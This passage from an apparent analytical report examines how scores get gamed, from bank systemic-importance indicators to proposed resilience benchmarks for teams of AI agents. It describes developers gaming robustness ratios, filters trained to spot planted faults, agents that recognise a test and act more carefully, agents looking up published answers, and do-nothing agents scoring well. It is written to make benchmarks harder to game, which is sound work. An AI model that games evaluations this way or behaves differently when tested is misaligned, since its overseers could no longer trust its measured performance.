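The obvious remedy is to measure more often. If a bank cuts an activity by 10% for one day, the effect on the recorded figure depends on how many days count:

| What regulators record | Fall in the recorded figure |
|---|---|
| Last day of the year | 10% |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 2.5% |
| Average of 12 month-ends | 0.8% |
| Average of about 250 working days | 0.04% |

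Experience with the leverage ratio, which limits how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital, suggests that this works. Banks in the European Union could calculate the ratio from their position at the end of each quarter, while some other countries required an average of daily values. According to a study that Naylor and colleagues cite, EU banks withdrew from the repo market at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere.

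The Basel Committee called such behaviour "unacceptable" in 2018 and proposed basing the importance score on averages in March 2024. The IIF opposed daily and monthly averages. More frequent reporting costs banks more, but less frequent averages would leave more room for temporary cuts. In May 2026, the Basel Committee reported only that it had taken stock of this work.

In March 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposed using daily or monthly averages for several indicators in the US version of the rules, replacing a 2023 proposal. It would also narrow the score bands, so that crossing a threshold carries a smaller penalty. This would weaken the incentive for banks just below a threshold to stay there. But narrower bands would also create more thresholds, so more banks would be close to one, and the incentive would be spread among them instead of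 removed.

The same proposal shows how much a score can depend on its reference point. American banks calculate one score from their share of worldwide activity and another from fixed dollar amounts. For the eight American banks classed as globally important, taken together, the first score fell by 3% between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, while the second rose by 18%. The Federal Reserve attributes the difference mainly to inflation and economic growth, and proposes dividing the fixed formula's main coefficients by 1.2. A relative score has the opposite weakness, because no bank's score would change if every bank doubled its risky activities.

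### What separates the cases

Some differences between the successes and the failures stand out:

| Case | Known in advance | Who measures | When | Result outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP | Sequences, but not the answers | Independent assessors | New proteins every two years | Predictions also good for other proteins |
| Crash ratings | The whole procedure | Insurers' institute | New models, with new tests added | Fewer deaths, but weaker protection on the untested side |
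| Car emissions | The whole procedure | Laboratories paid by manufacturers | Before sale | Much smaller improvement on the road |
| SPEC | All the programs | Manufacturers | When they choose | Some gains limited to one program |
| Bank scores | Indicators and date | Banks report their own figures | Mostly one day a year | Activity returns after the date |

Hidden answers protected CASP from gaming, but crash ratings helped drivers even though manufacturers knew exactly how each crash would happen. A car that protects a dummy in a real collision will usually protect a person in a similar one, so it is hard to improve the rating without making the car safer. Emission tests were also physical and public, but manufacturers could prepare cars for them and install software that recognised them.

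The two successes differ most clearly from the other cases in having independent testers. This is weak evidence that independence mattered, because five cases can't establish which feature made the difference, and the successes had several of these features at once. They also differed in other ways, such as the consequences of a bad result. A high emission figure or bank score could directly cost a company money, while a poor result in CASP brought no fine. The five cases may also not represent ratings in general, since they are well known partly because they turned out so well or so badly.

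Comparisons within one field are more informative because fewer other things differ. The two sides of the same SUV differed mainly in whether anyone tested them, and banks subject to the leverage ratio differed in whether regulators used the ratio from a single day or an average. These comparisons suggest that people improve what a test covers, during the period it covers. They don't show whether hidden answers or independent testers would have prevented the gaming of emission tests or SPEC scores.

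## How a resilience score could be gamed, and what would prevent it

As of late 2026, no public leaderboard appears to rank teams of agents by resilience. Researchers have compared small numbers of teams under planted faults or attacks, but mostly with their own tasks, faults and scores. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agent teams, notes that no earlier framework combined adjustable topologies with a standard set of attacks, defences and security measures.

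The nearest equivalent is Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which ranks 15 single agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines the tracker's overall score as the average of three parts: how consistent an agent is between runs, how well its stated confidence predicts its success, and how robust it is. Robustness to planted faults, such as timeouts and malformed replies, counts for a third of the robustness part and therefore a ninth of the overall score. Eight of the 15 agents have a perfect fault score, so that score hardly separates the agents.

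Nobody seems to have measured gaming of a resilience ranking. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, but they did not test this. The ways of gaming a score described here are therefore inferences from the formulas and from flaws in other benchmarks.

### A higher score for the weaker team

MAS-FIRE's robustness score counts only the tasks that a team solves when there is no fault. Suppose two teams each attempt 100 tasks. Team E solves 60 without the fault and 54 of those 60 with it, so it scores 90%. Team F solves 80 without the fault and 60 of those 80 with it, so it scores 75%. Team E ranks higher, although Team F solves more tasks both with and without the fault.

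Team F's developer could exploit this by running the test repeatedly to find the 20 tasks that the fault disrupts, then making the team give up on them. The team would solve 60 tasks both with and without the fault and score 100%. It would be no better at handling faults and would solve 20 fewer tasks in ordinary use.

The tracker's robustness rankings show that a ratio can favour weaker agents even when nobody is gaming it. These rankings also divide accuracy under a disturbance by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* covers general assistant tasks, and Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers simulated customer service. Multiplying accuracy by robustness gives a rough estimate of each agent's accuracy when something is disturbed:

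| Tasks | Place in robustness ranking | Ordinary accuracy | Robustness | Estimated accuracy when disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 1 | 37.8% | 0.98 | 37% |
| GAIA | 4 | 74.7% | 0.95 | 71% |
| τ-bench | 2 | 44.6% | 0.98 | 44% |
| τ-bench | 8 | 83.1% | 0.94 | 78% |

The τ-bench ranking uses only 26 tasks, so the gap between second and eighth place is about one task. Princeton publishes accuracy next to robustness, so readers can see the problem, but they would miss it if a company advertised only its place in the ranking.

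The remedy is to report both success without faults and success with them. A developer who knows how often faults occur can then calculate overall success. If a share *q* of runs contain a fault, overall success is (1 − *q*) × clean success + *q* × faulted success. A team that solves 80 tasks without a fault but only 40 with one would beat Team E overall unless more than 59% of runs contained a fault. However, few developers know *q*, and a ranking by faulted success alone would mostly reward general ability.

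### Recognising the planted errors

GPT-5-mini wrote MAS-FIRE's semantic faults from Jia and colleagues' templates, so a developer with similar templates could generate thousands of such faults and train a filter to recognise their style. Suppose a team without a filter fails 50 of 100 tasks that each contain a fault, and that it solves any task where a filter catches the fault. A filter that catches 90% of GPT-5-mini's faults but 10% of natural ones would reduce the failures to 5 on the benchmark but only to 45 in real use.

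Organisers could make the score harder to game by using several models to write the errors and by withholding some types of fault. If a team of agents does much better on the published types than on the withheld ones, its developer may have fitted it to the published ones. But the withheld types might also be harder to handle, so organisers would have to test teams built before the benchmark appeared for comparison.

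Natural errors from failed runs would be a better test, but they are slow to collect. Experts needed 27 minutes per log to label Who&When, and at that rate 1,000 errors would take about 450 hours. The errors would also become outdated as models improve, and an error from one team's run may not make sense in another's.

An agent might also recognise the test and behave more carefully than usual. When Princeton checked its GAIA software, it found the benchmark's name in file paths and removed it. This is an easy precaution for any benchmark.

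### Checking everything

A team can improve its score by checking every message if the benchmark doesn't count the extra work. MAS-FIRE's occurrence rate covers only runs that contain a fault, so a team that demanded a correction after every message would score 100%.

Planting a fault in every run also makes checking look more efficient than it is. Suppose a check uses 20,000 extra tokens per run and rescues half of the runs that contain a fault. In 1,000 benchmark runs, all with faults, it rescues 500, which works out to 40,000 tokens per rescue. If only 50 of 1,000 ordinary runs contain a fault, it rescues 25, at 800,000 tokens per rescue. If it also spoils 3% of the 950 fault-free runs, which would have succeeded without it, the team gains 25 correct results but loses about 28.

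Benchmarks should also report false alarms, spoiled results, tokens and time for fault-free runs. Including these runs roughly doubles the total number of runs if there is only one type of fault, but adds much less if many types share the same fault-free runs.

The cost figures also need checking. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that some costs on HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, were twice what they should have been, even though HAL uses a standard method to calculate costs for all its entries.

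### Stopping whenever in doubt

*ACIArena* (2026) tested seven teams against attacks. Camel appeared the most robust, but mainly because it was worse at following any instructions.

Success rates can reward inaction too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38% of the original airline tasks in τ-bench are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. It would score the same under almost any planted fault, which would give it a perfect robustness ratio.

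Stopping can still be the right decision, for example when a mistake would delete a customer's data. A benchmark could therefore count correct results, wrong results and stops separately. To combine them in one score, it could give 1 point for a correct result, 0 for stopping and −λ for a wrong result. If a team has a probability *p* of being right, continuing is worthwhile on average when

*p* − λ(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

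The team should continue if it is more than 50% likely to be right when λ = 1, or more than 90% likely when λ = 9. No single value of λ suits every use, so a team that ranks first for booking flights might rank lower for drafting text.

### Choosing the luckiest runs

Developers can raise any score by publishing only the best of many entries, as happened on Chatbot Arena. They can also raise a robustness ratio by lowering the clean score, which has the same effect on the ratio as raising the faulted score.

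Suppose a team has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks without a fault and a 60% chance with one, so its true ratio is 75%. Its developer runs each test ten times. On average, the best run with faults will solve about 67 or 68 tasks, and the worst run without faults will solve about 74. Using only those two runs gives a ratio of about 91%, although the team has not changed.

Developers can also choose a favourable definition of success. If each attempt has an independent 75% chance of succeeding, a system will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.9% of the time, but will succeed in all five only 24% of the time. Real attempts at the same task are not independent, so the difference would be smaller.

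To prevent this, organisers could run the tests themselves, fix the number of runs in advance and publish the average of all of them. They would then have to pay for the runs or charge a fee that small research groups might not be able to afford. They could also limit how many versions a developer may enter, but a strict limit makes it harder for honest developers to find out whether a change has helped.

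### Limiting what a hidden test reveals

Even if the test questions stay secret, each published score reveals something about them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on competitions in which entrants submit a list of yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many random lists, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. On average, the lists kept are right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

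On a leaderboard based on 4,000 questions, an attacker could use 1,000 random lists of answers to raise the score to roughly 61%, but would still be right only half the time on new questions.

Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, called the Ladder, that reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the entrant's previous best. In its basic form:

1. The organisers choose a minimum improvement, η.
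2. They score each new entry on the hidden test.
3. If it beats the entrant's published best by more than η, they publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, they show the old score again.

Suppose η is 2 percentage points and a developer's best published score is 70%. If its next three versions score 71%, 69% and 74.3%, the developer sees 70%, 70% and 74%. The developer can't tell that the first version scored slightly higher than the second, so it can't build up an advantage from many small chance differences.

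A second form of the Ladder sets the minimum improvement automatically, by requiring the gain to exceed the standard error of the difference between the two versions. If the two versions have different outcomes on 15% of 400 tasks, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, so the new version has to solve about eight more tasks than the old one.

With an ordinary leaderboard, the error an attacker can cause grows with √*k*, where *k* is the number of entries. With the Ladder and a test of *n* questions, the largest possible error grows only with (log *k* ÷ *n*)^(1/3). Going from 100 entries to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by 10 and the Ladder's largest possible error by about 1.26.

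However, the guarantee is weak for small tests. With 100 entries and 400 tasks, the size of MAS-FIRE's largest task set, the second expression is about 0.23, or 23 percentage points, before multiplying by a constant. In a simulated attack with 4,000 questions, the Ladder kept the error within what chance would produce, which is much better than this worst case.

Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable entries. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. Because the original competition had little overfitting, this is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest ranking, but it doesn't establish that the Ladder stops real entrants from gaming one.

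Entrants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed to guarantee the same accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

A resilience leaderboard could avoid the random-answer attack by asking developers to submit a working team of agents instead of a list of results. The Ladder would still be useful, because developers could otherwise enter many slightly different teams and keep every change that happened to raise the score. But it can't correct a bad scoring formula. A team that gained 10 points by stopping whenever it was uncertain would easily exceed the Ladder's minimum improvement.

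### Flaws in the test itself

Developers don't need to fit a team to hidden questions if the grading accepts work that doesn't solve the task. Zhu and colleagues compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help find such flaws. It has three parts:

- Task validity: an agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
- Outcome validity: the grader should report success only if the agent has solved the task.
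- Reporting: the benchmark's developers should disclose known flaws, statistical uncertainty and the scores of simple baselines.

The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. In one programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving any task because it had access to the files used for grading. Another overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests covered too few kinds of input. In a third, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, so the benchmark underestimated one agent's performance by 28 points.

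The checklist also helped improve CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Its grader had accepted signs of an attempted attack as proof that the attack had worked, which raised scores by up to 32.5 points. A resilience benchmark could make a similar mistake by counting every reaction to a fault as a recovery. Running a team that does nothing, and another that objects to every message, would be an easy way to find such flaws before publication.

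*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* points out that a benchmark can pass the checklist and still have measurement errors that change the order of the agents. It recommends that organisers publish the rankings before and after any change in grading, as the developers of τ²-bench did when they re-graded its banking tasks. Readers can then see how much of a team's rise comes from the new grading.

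### The objection to secret tests

Hidden tasks and withheld fault types make a benchmark harder to game, but they also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Outside review helped the tracker, whose preprint contained an error in the formula for consistency. The formula gave a task no credit unless all five runs had the same outcome, so a task solved in four of five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and Princeton corrected it.

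Making tasks public has also helped researchers find errors in them. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. If the tasks had been secret, agents might still be losing points for correct work.

Publishing a benchmark's answers is also risky because agents can look them up. Princeton found many cases of agents working on GAIA tasks going straight to a website that hosted the answers. It has since blocked the best-known copies but can't be sure of finding them all.

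Organisers can avoid much of this conflict by keeping only the current tasks secret. They can publish the formula, the grading software and sample tasks from the start, let independent reviewers inspect the hidden tasks, and release those tasks after each round, when new ones replace them. Outsiders could then check every result, though only after a delay. The organisers would need a steady supply of new tasks, and they would have to rerun some older teams each round to find out whether the new tasks were harder.

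A program that generates tasks and faults would reduce the work of writing new tests. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that can vary field names, replies and fault rates automatically, while Zhu and colleagues want the test environment frozen so that others can reproduce the results. Organisers could satisfy both by keeping the program's random seed secret during a round and publishing it afterwards, so that anyone could recreate the same tests. But if the program is public, developers can also use it to generate unlimited practice material and learn the patterns in its tests, so some of the faults would still have to come from another source.
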